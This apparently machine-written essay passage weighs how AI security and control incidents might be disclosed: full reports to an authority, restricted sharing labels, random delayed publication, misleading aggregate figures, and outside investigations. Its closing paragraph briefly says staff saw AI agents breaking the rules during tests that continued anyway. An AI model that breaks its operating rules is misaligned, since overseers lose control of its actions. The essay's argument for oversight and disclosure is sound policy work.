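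A full report to an authority is the best option for most control incidents, because it shows officials the failed safeguard without revealing it to attackers. But a collection of unfixed weaknesses at every major AI developer would be a valuable target for spies, so the authority would need very good security. Some agencies also have conflicting interests. The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and keeping a weakness secret might help it spy. In December it took the defensive step of urging owners of the government's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption, but the public still cannot tell whether the agency is also using the discovery. Swire argued in 2001 that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, so someone outside the agency should review its decisions to withhold weaknesses.

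Governments and companies already have ways to share information with a limited group. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a programme that lets companies share information about AI security incidents under legal protections and helps to identify and notify victims. Security workers also label documents to show how widely recipients may share them. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is labelled TLP:CLEAR, which allows unrestricted sharing. Stricter labels limit a document to a community, an organisation or named people.

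Small organisations can easily miss out on shared information. Jisc observes that the share of information exchanged privately between members of sharing communities seems to settle at about 80%. A dental practice is unlikely to have such private contacts, so it would benefit mainly if its IT contractor or security software vendors received the indicators and used them on its behalf.

If a company published every attack it detected, an attacker who saw no report could infer that it had not been detected. *Shostack + Friends Blog (2013)* proposed that defenders publish most attacks after cleaning up, but wait for a random time and keep a random 20 to 50% secret. Suppose a company detects 50 out of 100 attacks and keeps 30% of those secret. The public would not hear about 65 attacks, 15 of which the company had detected, so an attacker who saw no report would still have a 23% chance of having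 been detected. The company could abuse the scheme by withholding its most embarrassing cases, so an auditor should randomly select which cases to withhold. The company would still have to tell the authority and the victims about every case.

Aggregate figures give attackers almost no help, but they can mislead the public. Anthropic's dashboard reports that 94.2% of the findings that outside security firms reviewed for the company were real flaws. According to Cornelißen, this figure covers only about 17% of all findings and counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Even if the figure is accurate, readers can learn little from it about the unreviewed reports that maintainers receive. An auditor with access to the records could also publish the share of those reports that describe real flaws.

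Outside investigators can examine sensitive evidence and publish their conclusions without most of the details. Wijk and colleagues did this for the Hugging Face break-in and marked where they left out something important, which other investigators could also do. But OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. A regulator choosing its own questions could have asked why OpenAI let its tests continue after staff first saw agents breaking the rules.
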